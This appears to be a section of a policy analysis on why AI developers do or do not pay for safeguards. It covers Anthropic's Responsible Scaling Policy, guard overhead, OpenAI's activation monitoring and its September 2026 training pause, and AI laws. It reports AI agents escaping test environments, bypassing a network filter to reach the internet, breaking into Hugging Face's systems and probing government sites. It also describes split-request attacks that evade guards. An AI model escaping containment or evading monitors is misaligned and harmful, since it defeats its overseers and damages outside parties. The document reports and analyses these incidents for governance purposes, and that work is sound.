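This argument for relaxing safeguards doesn't apply to prompt injection. A defence against prompt injection protects the developer's own customers whatever its rivals do.

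The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a less strict policy that separates what it will do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

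The July 2026 version makes three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed the rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
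| One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The table has no binding promise for a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Jensen and colleagues, developers have the most reason to cut back on safety when the race is close.

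In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if another company releases one first. A defender could reply that the older promise would have been hard to keep. The new policy also makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' systems already pose high risks, it must publish a comparison with them. If that argument plays a major role, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision.

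Both policies also leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with high-risk capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this is a weak commitment because the framework doesn't say how much assurance is enough. Anthropic says it expects its protections to remain hard to get around, but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

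### Paying for guards and monitoring

The best-known sign that developers are reluctant to accept the drawbacks of robustness comes from Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the first guard's refusals and 23% compute overhead "limited the deployment viability" of the system. With a fixed number of chips, that overhead leaves about 19% less capacity for answering customers.

This supports the view that even a developer with a strong interest in safety resists a tax of that size. But Anthropic still made guards part of its standing protections, and its researchers found a design that adds only about 1% overhead. The earlier, higher overhead may have delayed wider use, but it also gave Anthropic a reason to look for a more efficient design.

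Even an imperfect guard may be worth using, because attackers who evade it may get less useful help. Cunningham and colleagues studied two attacks that split up a forbidden request and disguised the answer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Other attacks might reduce the model's abilities less, so a developer can't count on this effect.

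Refusals affect customers more visibly. Anthropic diverted most biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, which showed that it was willing to inconvenience paying customers to prevent misuse, at least for a time. However, its lapse with contractors' chats shows that a developer can accept an expensive safeguard and still fail to apply it everywhere.

OpenAI has accepted almost as much compute overhead as Anthropic's first guard added. In August 2026, it required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, with about 20% overhead, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Small classifiers read the model's internal activations at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI had also applied the monitoring since 7 August whenever its Astra model used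 tools.

The monitoring probably cost OpenAI some sales, because it used computing capacity that could have served new subscribers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra had strained its computing supply, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

The monitoring mainly looks for misconduct by the model, not attacks by users, so it is a safety tax but only partly a robustness measure. OpenAI adopted it after its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Misjudgements like this can lead a developer to underinvest in safety even when it has every incentive to prevent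 an accident.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network filter meant to keep it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their tool use, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

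The pause ended on 1 October, OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI said the pause had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that shifting the company's focus towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

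OpenAI paused its most valuable research even though no law required it to and rivals had not agreed to do the same. This counts against the strongest form of the underpayment theory, which holds that competition stops developers from making any expensive concession to safety.

OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence about robustness to attackers. The gap was in OpenAI's control of its own systems, and another escape could have exposed the company to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Days after the incident, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and it warned the agencies involved (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Fudenberg and Koh's models predict restraint when a disaster would damage the developer's own profits. A developer has less reason to stop when a jailbreak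 harms strangers instead.

The pause also lasted less than two weeks, a delay that matters only if a rival is very close behind. But OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

### What the laws and the White House accord require

Most of the new rules require developers to describe their safeguards rather than to reach a particular level of robustness.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Level of robustness |
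|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
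| EU AI Act | Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Test the most capable models against attack, assess and reduce serious risks | General duty, no fixed level |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December | None so far |

The details of the California and New York laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

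Disclosure can still change incentives, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A promise to maintain robust guards can therefore become enforceable. But each developer decides what to promise, and the risk of being punished for breaking a promise gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI addresses the California and EU rules in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it maintains alongside its Preparedness Framework.

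GovAI notes that the companies' own policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules. The laws therefore mostly spread an existing practice to developers that might have skipped it, without requiring the leading companies to do much more.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but the law's requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and may be far less than the price of a good defence against adversarial attacks.

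The EU can impose much larger penalties. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission has grounds to object to a fragile model. But the Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

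Article 15 of the Act mentions robustness by name. It requires systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to have an "appropriate level" of robustness, and lists adversarial examples among the threats to address where appropriate. It applies to systems built for these uses rather than to general-purpose models as such, and it also sets no numerical requirement.

The Commission may soon make its first serious use of its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to an October report by The Next Web.

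The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The standards could eventually include a minimum level of robustness, but the accord is voluntary. President Trump also said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Audits could help buyers tell robust models from fragile ones, which is hard to do from disclosure alone. OpenAI has already let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. If customers, insurers or courts act on such results, a developer with a fragile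 model will bear more of the cost of that fragility. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own policy won't reveal how easily attackers can defeat its safeguards.

### Can developers agree to pay together?

If every developer adopted the same safeguard at once, none would be at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has moved towards this idea. In October 2026, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for leading developers to act collectively and for governments to change incentives. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that developers would have to meet before building more capable systems.

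The first check would be about how well people can monitor a model, not how well it resists attack. The proposal also leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check. Even a clearer proposal might fail, because OpenAI needs its rivals to accept it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

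Antitrust law makes it riskier for developers to agree to slow down, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. A joint slowdown can look like such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI had been calling for a slower race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for a slowdown. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development.

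Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An agreement to use better guards would probably be easier to defend than one to delay new models, because it would not directly limit output. Developers can also make promises that depend on their rivals' behaviour without signing anything, as Anthropic did in its policy. But the subscribers' lawsuit is based on public statements, so even this approach may carry some legal risk. A government requirement would make agreements between competitors unnecessary and would bind developers that refuse to join one.
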